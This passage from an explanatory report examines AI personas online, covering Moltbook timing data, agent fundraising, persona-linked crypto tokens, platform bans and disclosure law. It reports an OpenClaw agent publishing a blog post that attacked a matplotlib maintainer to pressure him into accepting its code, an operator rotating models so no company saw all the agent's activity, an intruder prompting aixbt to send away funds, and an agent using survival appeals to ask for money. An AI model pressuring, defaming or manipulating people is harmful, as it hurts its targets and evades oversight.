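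Li applied this to the timing of posts but not comments, because agents often write comments in reaction to something. Only the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts had enough data.

| Coefficient of variation | Accounts | Share | Li's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 1,510 | 15.3% | Running on its own schedule |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 2,941 | 29.9% | Unclear |
| Above 1.0 | 5,387 | 54.8% | Under human influence |

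The other 82% of accounts had posted too little to classify, so the regular group makes up 2.7% of all accounts that posted and the irregular group makes up 9.6%.

### What the timing can and cannot prove

Lewis accepts that regular timing is good evidence of automation but replies that irregular timing doesn't prove a human author. An agent may act outside its schedule because another agent mentioned it, it is retrying after a usage limit, or its owner's laptop was shut. It may also run on schedule but decide not to post.

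If an agent wakes at exact intervals and posts with probability p each time, the coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is √(1 − p). To score below 0.5, it has to post at more than three quarters of its wake-ups. An agent that posts at a quarter of them scores 0.87 and falls in the unclear group, even with no human involved. OpenClaw also lets operators restrict the heartbeat to certain hours. An agent that posts every hour on the hour from 9 in the morning until 9 at night has twelve one-hour gaps and one twelve-hour gap each day. Its coefficient is 1.6, the same as for the evening of play described above.

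Busy accounts on Moltbook did behave like this. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active agents that were still running at the end of their study. By their measure, 99 had irregular timing, with rapid bursts of activity separated by idle periods. But the agents typically acted within four minutes of their last action, and often within one, a pace no person could keep up for weeks. The study does not directly test Li's method, because it included comments.

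Regular timing doesn't prove that an account's content is independent of its operator. A simple script can publish a person's advertisements every four hours, and an agent can write every word itself and still serve its operator's purposes. Two of eudaemon_0's comments, each more than 700 characters long, appeared less than a thousandth of a second apart, so a machine must have sent them. But eudaemon_0 posted mostly about trust between agents, and its job was to build a security tool in that field for its owner. Li concedes that timing doesn't settle the question, and found almost no relationship between an account's timing and signs of promotion or assigned tasks in its posts.

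The method's main support comes from an outage. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours after the security breach, and when it returned on 3 February it had reset every agent's login, so operators had to re-authenticate their agents before the agents could post. In the first six hours after the site returned, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that people were behind the irregular accounts, because operators who were paying attention would return first.

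The baseline of 36.9% is hard to reconcile with the 54.8% in the table. Li also writes that regular agents resumed before human operators did, citing a rise in their share from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after it. The reset makes that claim doubtful, because even a fully automatic agent needed a person to log it back in. The paper gives both 31 January and 1 February as the start of the outage, and only the second date fits a length of 44 hours. Yet Lewis quotes a Moltbook post from 2 February, when the site should have been down.

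Of the 629 accounts that posted with regular timing in the first part of the study, 474 (75%) posted nothing more. This count starts around 5 February, two days after the site came back, so it doesn't show that the shutdown drove them away. Li thinks many were experiments that their owners abandoned, which fits the wider departure of accounts from the site.

The study's best-known conclusion is that people were behind the viral stories. Li traced six themes to their first appearance and found that none began with a regular account. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because only four of the six first authors had enough posts to classify. If those four had been drawn at random from the classified accounts, there would have been a 51% chance that none was regular. Li also counts a steep fall in a theme after the restart as a sign of human promotion. Hostility to humans, for example, fell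 from 0.43% of posts to 0.06%. People may have stopped promoting it, but it may also have faded on its own, as fads do.

The Wiz data show that relatively few people owned the agents and that outsiders could post through them. The timing data show that most of the busier accounts were not simply posting at regular intervals. It is not known how many of those accounts had a person choosing the words.

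### Names that change hands

Followers usually can't see any of these stores directly, so they rely on the name. The economist Steven Tadelis modelled the sale of names in *What's in a Name?* (1999). In his model, a firm's only asset is its name, which carries its record, and customers can't see when the owner changes. People therefore buy and sell names with good records, and the buyer gets a reputation that someone else earned.

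Tadelis proved that, in the model, competent sellers cannot be the only ones who buy good names. Suppose customers pay in advance, $100 for work they expect to be careful and $70 when they know nothing about the seller. If only careful sellers bought good names, customers would trust those names completely and pay $100. A careless seller who bought one would then also receive the extra $30 on the next job. A good name is worth more to careful sellers because they can keep its record clean for longer, but careless sellers also have a reason to buy one, since they would struggle to build a good record themselves.

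A persona fits the model well because its operator can sell the login, the character file and the memories together, and the new owner can go on posting in the same voice. Dapper Labs' purchase of the company behind Miquela was public, but sales of small accounts usually aren't. The prospect of a sale also gives an operator who plans to quit a good reason to protect the persona's record until the end.

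A change of model has the same effect on followers as a hidden sale of the persona. The model's developer can force this change on the operator by updating or withdrawing a version. A public log of changes in model and ownership would solve much of this problem, though followers would have to trust the operator to keep it honestly.

### Personas that users or a company keep going

Some personas have no main account and no single operator. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), an essay by Adele Lopez on LessWrong, describes characters that appeared in many people's private conversations with chatbots, especially OpenAI's GPT-4o, from the spring of 2025. The characters had a similar mystical style and often talked about spirals and awakening. Devoted users published the characters' manifestos, shared prompts to bring out a similar character in someone else's chatbot, and saved texts to restore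 their own character in a new conversation.

Here the users took the place of the character file, the memory and the operator. Such a persona is hard to shut down, because closing one account leaves all the other copies. It is also unclear in what sense it is one persona. Two users' versions might share a vocabulary but no memories, so they resemble a genre of character more than a single public figure. Lopez relied heavily on what people chose to post publicly, which can show that the pattern exists but not how common it is.

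Users sometimes try to preserve the model itself. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, enough people objected that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Characters that ran on the model could then continue for a while, but their survival depended on a commercial decision.

Anthropic went further with Claude 3 Opus, one of the models behind the Infinite Backrooms. The company retired it in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users. When Anthropic interviewed the model before its retirement, it expressed an interest in continuing to share its reflections. Anthropic suggested a blog and set up Claude's Corner for weekly essays. Staff review the essays before publication but said they would not edit them and would rarely veto one.

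A persona usually keeps its name while the model behind it changes, but the blog keeps the same model. Readers know which model writes the essays, and it no longer receives updates. Anthropic still runs the model, supplies its prompts and publishes the results. The model said it wanted to write, but this is uncertain evidence of a lasting preference because its answers depend partly on how the interviewer asks. Anthropic could test the preference by repeating the interview many times with different wording, much as Ayrey asked Truth Terminal more than once about GOAT.

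## How attention becomes money, help or pressure

An audience benefits a persona only when some of its members act, for instance by giving money, buying something or passing a message on. The average result of an appeal is a product:

people reached × share who act × value of each act

If 10,000 people see an appeal and one in 1,000 gives $30, the appeal raises $300 on average. The people who see it may be far fewer than the account's followers. Some followers can also do much more than others, so it is best to calculate each group's contribution separately and add the results.

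| Who sees the appeal | People reached | Share or chance who act | Value of each act | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary followers | 10,000 | 0.1% | $30 | $300 |
| One rich follower | 1 | 1% | $50,000 | $500 |
| One well-connected follower | 1 | 10% | $6,000 | $600 |

The rich follower might give as much as Marc Andreessen gave Truth Terminal. The well-connected one might share the appeal with 200,000 people, who would give at the same rate as ordinary followers. The probabilities are invented, but they show how one person with a small chance of acting can be worth more to the appeal than 10,000 others.

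The rich follower is also much less reliable than a large group of ordinary ones. An appeal to 10,000 ordinary followers will almost certainly raise something, but the rich follower gives nothing 99 times out of 100, so most personas that depend on such a gift will never get one.

### Donations in the AI Village

The AI Village is a public experiment in which AI agents pursue goals on the open internet. According to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*, the first season had four agents, each with a computer and web access, who shared a chat room with members of the public. They worked about two hours a day for 30 days and raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium, or about $33 for each hour the experiment ran, before subtracting the cost of the models.

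Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the successful work. It set up a donation page and a Twitter account, sent a press release and answered questions from the public. OpenAI's o1 tried to build enough karma to post on Reddit, but Reddit suspended it for being a bot.

People in the chat both helped and hindered the agents. When Claude tried to thank donors, it made up an email address, and a human had to explain that debugging would not get the message delivered. Other visitors asked the agents for computer games, maths tutoring in Spanish and a four-day itinerary for Warsaw. The organisers had to start moderating the chat sooner than planned.

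The spectators' largest contribution was money. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) reports that people watching the agents were the main source of donations. When the project repeated the fundraiser in 2026, with much more capable models and a similar number of hours, the agents raised only $510. AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase* reports that the money came from 17 donors, an average of $30 each, and that the agents made 29 campaign pages.

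Tekofsky's main explanation is that fewer people were excited to follow along. Humans could no longer write in the chat, and a fundraiser run by AI was no longer a novelty. The agents also aimed most of their promotion at other AIs. Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on ClawPrint, a small blogging platform for agents, where few readers could have had money to give. GPT-5.4 gained barely ten followers on Twitter, where Sonnet had gained hundreds the year before.

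The models, the chat and the public mood all changed at once, so the comparison can't show how much each mattered. It does show that producing more and better material is not enough to raise more money. In both years the agents influenced how much people gave, but the donations were for the charities, so the agents had no money of their own to spend.

An AI fundraiser can do far better when it works for an organisation that people already support. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can AI Raise Money and Not Replace Humans?* (2025) reports that an avatar that identified itself as AI helped raise $2 million for 50 institutions in less than a year, an average of $40,000 each. It contacted donors by text and email, and its early users included more than a dozen colleges and universities. Some donors would presumably have given anyway, so the avatar's contribution was smaller than the total.

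### Asking strangers for $20

Agents from a company called iLands tried to raise money without an audience. Tangermann (2026) reports in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* that the news site Futurism received more than a dozen emails from them in six weeks. The agents had human names but said in the subject line that they were AI. Many offered to write articles for a fee, though a publisher that wanted AI articles could generate its own for almost nothing. Others offered fact-checking or the chance to "name any street on Earth".

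One agent, Yun, wrote that it had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20 from outside the platform. Its service listing had received no orders in 26 days. Its email to one publication had bounced, and it had not approached another because that publication had a policy against AI-written submissions.

Yun also wrote that each action used up part of an internal token budget, which made finding work "a survival mechanic for me". Its profile picture appeared to show a child. Tangermann took this as an attempt to make people feel that refusing to pay would kill someone. But the budget is part of the platform's design, and iLands could presumably refill it or stop deducting tokens for actions, so readers had little reason to treat the shortage as an emergency.

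These agents reached few people, who had no reason to trust them and no use for what they were selling. Yun reported no income, so the agent, its owner and iLands had no money to control.

Yun's failure is public only because the agent emailed a journalist about it. Most operators who earn nothing have no reason to announce it, while those who succeed often have a course, a coin or an advertising service to sell. Published cases therefore make turning attention into money look much easier than it is.

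### Coins tied to a persona

A token lets a persona's audience bet on how popular the persona will become. One of the most successful examples was aixbt, an agent that posts about cryptocurrency markets on X. It runs on Virtuals Protocol, a service that lets anyone create an agent and sell a token attached to it. CoinDesk (2024) reported at the end of December that aixbt had gained more than 240,000 followers since November and that its token was worth nearly $500 million.

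The AIXBT token peaked at about $0.94 in January 2025 and had fallen by roughly 98% by 2026, according to *AIXBT Explained* (2026), a guide from the cryptocurrency payments company Plisio. The account's following nearly doubled over the same period.

| | December 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Followers on X | 240,000 | 450,000 |
| Market value of the token | About $500 million | About $22 million |
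| Market value per follower | About $2,080 | About $49 |

Tokens linked to AI agents fell as a group after mid-January 2025, so much of this decline probably had little to do with aixbt's own posts. As with GOAT, the token's market value was never income for the persona, since an operator profits only by selling tokens or collecting fees.

aixbt also used the token to restrict access to its product, which required 600,000 tokens. Plisio calculates that these would have cost about $570,000 at the peak and about $13,000 in 2026. Few people can have thought market commentary was worth the higher price, but someone who expected the token to keep rising could see the purchase as an investment with commentary included.

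In March 2025, an intruder got into the dashboard of the AI agent aixbt and entered prompts that made it send away about 55 ether, then worth around $100,000, according to the OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025). The theft showed that anyone with access to the dashboard could make the agent send its funds.

Jean Philanthrope's coin made money for its creator in a different way. Fortin reports that the coin, JEANPHIL, appeared on Pump.fun on 19 September 2026, two days after the first video. Its market value reached about $12.2 million a week later and fell to around $2 million by 2 October. It then rose by 530% in seven days before losing half its value, and by 26 October it was about $3.6 million. A 530% rise from $2 million would have taken it above the earlier peak, so the rebound probably started from a lower value.

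Pump.fun pays a coin's creator a commission on every trade, whether the price is rising or falling, so the creator could earn money throughout these swings. Fortin, citing the French magazine *L'ADN*, reports that the creator staked about $43 and earned more than $100,000 in commission. At an illustrative commission of 0.5%, earning $100,000 would take $20 million of trading. The same few million dollars can change hands many times, so a coin that excites people can reach that volume without much new money.

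Even $100,000 was a modest return for so many views. Jean Philanthrope's most popular video alone had more than 35 million, so the return was less than $3 per thousand views. Cybernews, a technology news site, searched the blockchain and found no large sale from the creator's wallet, which is evidence against the simplest kind of fraud. But a creator who earns commission can make money without selling, and buyers can still lose nearly all their money.

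The creator remains anonymous. He told VRT, Belgium's Flemish public broadcaster, that the character came first and the coin resulted from the attention it drew. Toggweiler says the character existed to promote the coin. The gap was only two days, which makes the creator's version doubtful. The coin's official website names no owner and lists "Jean Phil" as the person responsible for visitors' data.

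Fortin reports that only about three in 1,000 tokens on Pump.fun reach a real market. At $43 per token, an operator would spend about $14,300 on average for each one that reached a real market, and many of those would probably earn far less than JEANPHIL.

### Advertising income

Advertising is a more conventional way to make money. A brand pays the persona's operator to make promotional posts. Some operators also earn from subscriptions and from commission on products that followers buy through a link.

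The best-known earnings figure is for Aitana López, the character from the Barcelona agency The Clueless. Rijo notes that Business Insider reported earnings of up to $11,000 in a month in 2023, and that other outlets have given figures from €4,000 to about $17,000. All of these figures come from the agency, which benefits from high ones because its business is making virtual influencers, and nobody has audited them. "Up to" describes the best month, which may be far above a typical one. The money also has to pay the staff who plan and produce Aitana's posts.

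There is even less evidence for claims about Juanito Bravo. In October 2026, accounts on X repeated that it had made $13,700 from a single clip within two days of launch. The figure can't be traced, and Broderick suggested that someone might have made it up and paid people to repeat it.

The $13,700 figure is plausible, which may have helped it spread, but that doesn't show that anybody paid it. Over the 20 million views of the character's biggest video, it would be about 69 cents per thousand views, well below the rate for Jean Philanthrope's coin.

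Legal duties fall on the people and companies behind an advertisement. Rijo explains that since July 2023, American endorsement rules have covered endorsers who merely "appear to be" individuals, so a virtual influencer's paid posts need the same disclosure as a human's. Since June 2026, New York has also fined advertisers $1,000 for knowingly failing to disclose a synthetic performer and $5,000 for later violations.

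### Help that is not money

Followers can also give a persona their time, knowledge or contacts. This kind of help depends on audience size differently from donations. Donations add up, so twice as many similar followers give about twice as much. A question usually needs only one good answer. If each reader independently has a chance q of knowing the answer and offering it, the chance that at least one of N readers does so is:

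1 − (1 − q)^N

If each reader has a one in 1,000 chance of providing an answer, an audience of 100 will produce one about 10% of the time, an audience of 1,000 about 63% of the time and an audience of 3,000 about 95% of the time. Beyond that, more readers of the same kind add almost nothing. A few thousand attentive people may therefore be as useful to a persona as a few million for fixing a bug or finding a contact.

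Correcting Claude's invented email address was help of this sort, since a single spectator could see the mistake the agent had missed. Conor Grogan, who had expertise that most followers lack, offered to help Truth Terminal set up a secure wallet. Neither helper needed payment, though both acted in public, where helping a famous AI can bring some attention.

Operators can also make it easy for fans to promote a character. Jean Philanthrope's website has a tool that adds his blond bob and moustache to a visitor's photograph, with three free tries a day. Anyone who shares the result advertises the character, and indirectly the coin, to their friends.

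An audience that gives such help also demands attention in return, and an agent that answers everyone can end up working for its audience. Every agent in the first AI Village season was liable to drop its work when a visitor asked for something. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was briefly diverted from effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good, to the video-game company EA Sports.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

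An agent can also use public attention against someone who refuses it something. Scott Shambaugh volunteers as a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an agent using the account crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to make the code faster. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, recounts that Shambaugh closed the proposal and the agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice.

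The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw. Shambaugh believes it meant to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions, partly to limit the work for volunteers. He had also reserved this task for beginners and had spent longer preparing it than the change would have taken. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile and depended too much on the machine running the code, so they would not have accepted it from anyone.

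The attack failed to get the code accepted, but it persuaded some readers. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog rather than to his account or the original discussion. His estimate is an impression of comments about himself, and commenters are rarely typical readers. The pattern is still plausible, because checking the agent's story took much more effort than reading it.

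Ars Technica, a technology news site, then made things worse by publishing an article containing quotations that Shambaugh had never written. It later withdrew the article and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations.

Unlike fundraising, pressure can work if only the target gives in. The audience matters because the target fears what it will believe. MJ Rathbun didn't need a large following, since linking to its post in the matplotlib discussion was enough to reach Shambaugh and his colleagues. Even a post with few readers could worry someone whose future employer might find it in a search.

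The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software. He said he gave the agent very little guidance, mostly short messages such as "Respond how you want," and neither asked for the attack nor read it before publication. He said he told the agent to act more professionally after it reported negative reactions. He apologised to Shambaugh if the experiment had harmed him.

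He also published the agent's SOUL.md file, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God." Its instructions included having strong opinions, supporting free speech, not letting humans or AI intimidate it, and "Don't be an asshole." A model following these instructions could easily have treated a rejection as bullying, though none of them told it to attack people who rejected its code. OpenClaw agents can edit this file, so the published text doesn't show who wrote each line.

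Shambaugh believes the operator's claim that the agent probably wrote the post on its own. But the evidence is mostly the operator's word, which is hard to check because he is anonymous, and he had an obvious reason to play down his part. Shambaugh also argues that it матters little whether the agent acted on its own, since the harassment was easy to carry out and hard to trace either way. That is true for victims, but the question matters a great deal for judging what AI agents do without instructions.

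The operator's control is much clearer. He chose the models, switching between several companies' models so that no company could see everything the agent did, and he could have stopped the agent at any time. Shambaugh explains in a later post, copied on Longterm Wiki, that the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts so that it could not leak the operator's personal data. The operator took no similar precaution for the people it might write about, and he has not explained why he left it running for six days after the attack.

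Shambaugh is more worried that one person with a hundred agents could do this to thousands of people. At that scale, a low success rate would be enough. If one target in 100 gave in, 1,000 attacks would produce ten concessions, with little risk to an operator who stayed anonymous. Public outrage would probably not grow with the number of attacks, because MJ Rathbun, like the first AI Village fundraiser, got much of its attention from being new. Later victims might get less publicity and sympathy, but the accusations would still appear in searches for their names.

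## How an AI persona loses its standing

A persona can lose its standing even when the model behind it works well. Its audience may turn against it, the platform may remove its account, someone may steal the account, or the operator may stop funding or maintaining it. More than one of these can happen to the same persona. Meta, for example, neglected its AI profiles long before the public rejected them.

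### Neglect, then rejection, at Meta

In 2023, Meta launched 28 AI profiles, most of them based on celebrities. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), it quietly dropped the celebrity profiles in August 2024 because few users were interested, which left about a dozen others online. 404 Media's *Meta's AI Profiles Are Indistinguishable From Terrible Spam That Took Over Facebook* reported that users had almost universally ignored the remaining profiles and that none had posted since April 2024, although anyone could still chat with them.

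Around the end of 2024, a Meta executive told the *Financial Times* that the company expected AI characters to exist on its platforms much as ordinary accounts do. People went looking for such characters, found profiles from 2023 and assumed that the plan had begun. One profile, Liv, claimed to be a "proud Black queer momma of two". Axios' *Meta deletes 2023 AI-generated profiles after uproar* (2025) reports that when *Washington Post* columnist Karen Attiah asked about its creators, Liv replied that they were mostly white and included no Black people, and that its own existence "currently perpetuates harm". Users also found that they could not block the profiles. Meta deleted them on 3 January 2025, saying this was to fix the blocking bug. Axios counts all 28 profiles in this removal, although most had already gone.

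Liv's answers are poor evidence about who made it. Another profile, Grandpa Brian, told a reporter that it had appeared on Instagram in 2020, three years before the launch, and had spent two years deceiving people. CNN (2025) called Brian an unreliable narrator. A language model that has no information about its origins will often make up an answer that suits the conversation, and Attiah's questions invited a confession. The answers still hurt Meta, because it could not easily dismiss them without admitting that nothing the character said about itself was reliable.

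Futurism's *Fake Friends* reports that a Meta spokesperson said people had managed the accounts. That may be true of the posts, which SiliconANGLE describes as a mixture of human and machine work. But the chats continued for nine months after the last post, and a character left to chat unattended can embarrass its owner.

Meta's AI profiles had almost no audience left to lose, and much of the anger came from people who had only just heard of them. The anger ended the profiles quickly because Meta owned both the characters and the platform and had little to gain from keeping Liv or Brian. An independent persona with loyal fans might survive the same week of outrage, or even gain followers from it.

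Neglect is probably the most common way an AI persona loses its standing. It's also the hardest to put a date on, because the account stays up and the follower count barely changes. Most neglected personas never attract a scandal, and hardly anyone complained when most of Moltbook's agents stopped posting.

### Blocking on Bluesky

Bluesky users could act against an unwelcome account in a way that Meta's users could not. On 28 March 2026, Bluesky announced Attie, an app that builds a custom feed from a plain-language description. Tangermann (2026), in *Bluesky Users Respond With Overwhelming Disgust to Platform's New AI*, describes replies such as a polite request not to explain the product any further. Attie is only a partial comparison because it is a tool and doesn't post as a character, though it has its own Bluesky account.

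Within a day, that account was the second most blocked on the site, after US vice-president JD Vance's. By 31 March, 142,695 users had blocked it and 2,259 had followed it, according to MediaCat's *Bluesky trials agentic social app*.

Being blocked does an account more lasting damage than being ignored, because people who block it won't see later posts they might have liked unless they unblock it. An account that makes a bad first impression therefore has fewer potential followers, even if it improves.

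Bluesky had 47 million registered users in October, according to 24matins' *Attie* (2026), so about 0.3% of them had blocked Attie in those first days. The share of active users must be higher, since many registered accounts are dormant, but it could still be a small minority. The number of blocks therefore doesn't support Tangermann's suggestion that most users objected.

The hostility did not end the product either. In October Bluesky extended Attie so people could make websites, games and quizzes with it. People can use a tool without following its account, but a persona has little to offer if hardly anyone will let it into their feed.

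### A talk at LinkedIn, then a ban

Kyle Law was the AI chief executive of HurumoAI, a start-up that the journalist Evan Ratliff founded in June 2025 and staffed with AI agents for his podcast, *Shell Game*. In Feltman's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, Ratliff says he told the agents to make LinkedIn profiles, and they logged in and filled in the details. LinkedIn soon banned all of them except Kyle.

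Kyle was very good at the short, confident business advice that does well on the site. It wrote in one post that hiring was easy and in another that it was hard. Kyle gained more than 300 connections, and Ratliff thinks most, but not all, of them knew it was an AI.

LinkedIn's marketing department had heard the podcast and invited Ratliff and Kyle to speak to its staff. They gave the talk by video, and Ratliff believes more than 500 employees attended. LinkedIn banned Kyle the next day, less than a year after the company's founding. The timing suggests that the talk brought Kyle to the attention of someone who enforced the rules, though LinkedIn may already have been considering a ban.

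Being open about Kyle did not protect it, because LinkedIn's terms exclude bots even when their audience knows they are bots. According to Ratliff, the company objected to "inauthentic engagement". He replied that the platform was already inauthentic because half its users have AI write their posts. He may be right about the writing, but people who post AI-written advice, unlike Kyle, risk their own names and careers if it is bad.

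The ban cut Kyle off from only one audience. It remained chief executive of HurumoAI and kept pitching to investors, though it has not yet raised any money. Tom, the agent that Wikipedia's editors blocked, also stayed active elsewhere. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes Tom's blog, where Tom insisted that it had chosen its own subjects, including the AI safety topics constitutional AI and scalable oversight.

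LinkedIn has since become stricter. *LinkedIn increases push against inauthentic activity* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the platform stepped up its work against AI-generated junk while its number of active users in the EU stayed flat. *LinkedIn cracks down on AI-generated comments* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that it also moved against those comments in November. Weibo, by contrast, gave its top influencers an AI agent to write such replies, so a persona's chances of removal depend heavily on where it posts.

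### When someone else takes the account

A thief has much less reason than an owner to protect a persona's reputation. Thieves expect to lose a stolen account within hours or days, so they will probably take whatever they can at once. The attackers who promoted a fake token from Andy Ayrey's personal account did this, as did the intruder who made aixbt send away its ether.

Followers may not be able to tell whether an account has really been stolen or the theft is part of the persona's story. In April 2018 Miquela's creators staged a "hack" of the character's account, which led to the revelation that the same start-up, Brud, had created both Miquela and a rival character. Rijo notes that *Time* named Miquela one of the 25 most influential people on the internet two months later, so the stunt evidently did little harm. But it could make a real theft harder to deal with, because followers who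 remember the stunt may take a genuine warning as more fiction.

To recover a stolen account, the rightful holder usually has to convince the platform that the account is theirs. A persona can't do this for itself, and an anonymous operator may also find it difficult because the platform has no named person to return the account to.

### Why losing a name may not deter misconduct

The threat of a ban or a ruined reputation should discourage misconduct, but only if the operator has to live with the loss. On many platforms, they can open another account. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes what happens to trust in a community where anyone can do this for free.

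In each round of the model, players meet in random pairs and each chooses whether to cooperate or cheat. The table shows the points for each pair of choices.

| | The other player cooperates | The other player cheats |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You get 1, they get 1 | You get −1, they get 2 |
| You cheat | You get 2, they get −1 | You both get 0 |

Everyone can look up how any name has behaved, but not who is behind it. Players also don't know which round will be their last.

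If names are permanent, a mild punishment is enough to deter cheating. Players cheat anyone who cheated in the previous round and cooperate with everyone else. Cheating a cooperative partner gains 1 point, because the cheater gets 2 instead of 1. In the next round, the cheater has to cooperate to regain good standing and gets −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2 points. Cheating therefore brings no net gain on average to a player with at least an even chance of playing the next round.

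Players who can change their names at no cost can escape punishment for cheating. A player can cheat, take a new name, meet someone who trusts newcomers, and cheat again. The community can prevent this by trusting newcomers only after they have cooperated for one round while established players cheat them.

The next table compares two players who each stay for ten rounds and, to keep the sums simple, meet only established players.

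| | Honest player who keeps one name | Player who cheats and then changes name |
|---|---|---|
| Others trust newcomers at once | 10 points | 20 points |
| Newcomers pay dues for one round | 8 points | 5 points |

With dues, the honest player loses 1 point in the first round and gains 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 8. The cheat owes dues again under every new name, so he loses 1 point and then gains 2 in each of the five pairs of rounds, and now finishes behind with 5.

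When an established player exploits an honest newcomer who has yet to earn trust, the newcomer ends up 2 points worse off than if others had trusted them at once. The established player gains only 1 extra point, so the community as a whole loses.

Friedman and Resnick considered rules that are gentler on newcomers. If everyone agreed to cheat forever after a single offence by anyone, nobody would have a reason to offend, and newcomers could be welcome from the start. But one mistake, or one person who enjoys causing trouble, would then end all cooperation. Friedman and Resnick proved that if mistakes or malicious players are even slightly likely, no stable arrangement in their model can achieve substantially more cooperation than dues. When people can change their names freely, they therefore can't do much better than a system that distrusts newcomers.

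### What cheap AI accounts change

The model already assumes that new names are free, so cheap accounts don't change that part of the argument. But AI makes a newcomer's dues easier to meet. On a real platform, those dues are often weeks of useful posting that few people notice, which is tedious for a person but takes little effort with an automated account.

Suppose automation reduces the points lost in a round of dues from 2 to 0.1, while cheating still gains 1 point. The community would need at least ten rounds of dues to make cheating unprofitable for an automated player. An honest person would still lose 2 points a round, or 20 in total, which is twice what they could earn from ten rounds of full cooperation. A community that relies on time served would have to either admit the automated cheats or drive away the people.

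AI can also increase the number of newcomers. Digg, a link-sharing site, said that sophisticated AI agents and automated accounts found its new test version within hours. It admitted that it had underestimated their scale and speed, according to Rogelberg (2026). Digg made the statement while announcing layoffs, so it had a motive to blame outsiders, but the admission also reflected badly on its own preparations.

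A Press Herald columnist put the market price of a verified account from 2009 at about $900 and compared it to a deposit that the owner risks with every tweet. By the same reasoning, a persona with millions of followers has far more to lose than a week-old one, which has almost nothing at stake. The owner risks less if they can sell the account before misbehaving.

An operator may stand to lose esteem as well as money. *Esteem, Identifiability and the Internet* (Brennan and Pettit, 2004) argues that the wish to be well thought of still influences people who use pseudonyms, even though they can escape a bad reputation by changing names. That seems right for an operator like Ayrey, who is publicly associated with one persona, but it is less convincing for someone who runs a hundred disposable personas and would not be embarrassed by any of them.

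Friedman and Resnick discuss two alternatives to dues. An entry fee for each name would let communities trust newcomers at once, but it would exclude people who can't afford it. A fee would also make a hundred names a hundred times as expensive as one, which matters more now than it did in 2001. The other alternative is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier, which hides a person's real name but limits them to one identifier per community, so a ban would keep them out permanently.

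It is hard to check that each person gets only one identity. Ford and Strauss (2008) proposed "pseudonym parties", where people would collect a single online identity in person. Software can't attend, so every persona in such a system would use up some real person's only identity. LinkedIn is trying something less demanding. Members' own networks could soon help to verify them, according to *LinkedIn is making it easier for you to get verified* (Moore, 2026). Newcomers would then depend on other people's willingness to vouch for them, which an agent can't gain just by posting for longer.

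### Whom the rules bind

Laws and platform terms place duties on the people and companies behind a persona, who can change its name more easily than their own identities. None of the rules below binds the persona itself.

| Rule | Who must comply | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1), from August 2026 | The AI system's provider | Ensure that people know they are dealing with AI |
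| EU AI Act, Article 50(4), from August 2026 | The deployer, meaning whoever uses the system professionally | Disclose deepfakes |
| New York's synthetic performer law, from June 2026 | Advertisers who know that the performer is synthetic | Disclose this conspicuously in the advertisement |
| California's bot law, from July 2019 | The person or company using the bot | Not mislead people about its artificial identity to sell something or influence a vote |
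| US rule on fake followers, from October 2024 | Sellers and buyers of fake followers | Not trade in them to misrepresent influence for commercial purposes |
| Platform terms | The account holder | Label AI content or, on some sites, not automate the account at all |

Rijo explains that Article 50(1) covers personas that chat with their followers. According to the National Law Review, the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. These two transparency duties still began on 2 August. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms.

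Under the Act, someone who runs a character purely as a hobby is not a deployer, so Article 50(4) doesn't apply to them. Providers don't have to tell people they are interacting with an AI when that is already obvious, which probably helps an openly artificial character like Neuro-sama. Deepfakes that are evidently artistic or satirical need only a less intrusive disclosure, but Rijo describes this exception as narrow.

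American law deals mainly with selling. The endorsement rules mentioned earlier, which apply to a persona's paid posts, come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC also has a rule on fake followers from bots or stolen accounts, which a buyer breaks only if they knew or should have known that the followers were fake. Most of these rules don't apply to a persona that jokes about politics and sells nothing. California's law could still apply if the operator used the persona to deceive people about what it was in order to win their votes.

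Other countries have gone further on labels. China has required visible and hidden labels on AI-generated images, sound and video since September 2025. India's advertising standards body has said since 2021 that virtual influencers must disclose that they are not real people.

Platforms' rules on AI accounts and content differ more than governments' do. As of October 2026, Instagram asks operators to switch on an "AI-generated profile" setting, TikTok asks for a label on realistic AI posts, and YouTube has a similar setting for altered content. X's developer policy has long required anyone who runs a bot through its programming interface to state what the account is and who is responsible for it, while LinkedIn doesn't allow bots.

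Some platforms also restrict the sale of accounts. Instagram's terms forbid users to buy, sell or transfer an account, but people still trade established social media accounts. The rule is hardest to apply when a whole business is sold, as when Dapper Labs bought the company behind Miquela.

### Evidence of enforcement

Few of these rules have a long record. By early December 2026, the Article 50 duties had applied for four months and New York's law for less than six, too short a time to judge either by its fines. Before it had a specific rule against fake followers, the FTC reached a settlement in 2019 with Devumi, a company that sold them, and with its owner. Devumi was a large seller with a business address, and small buyers are much harder to find.

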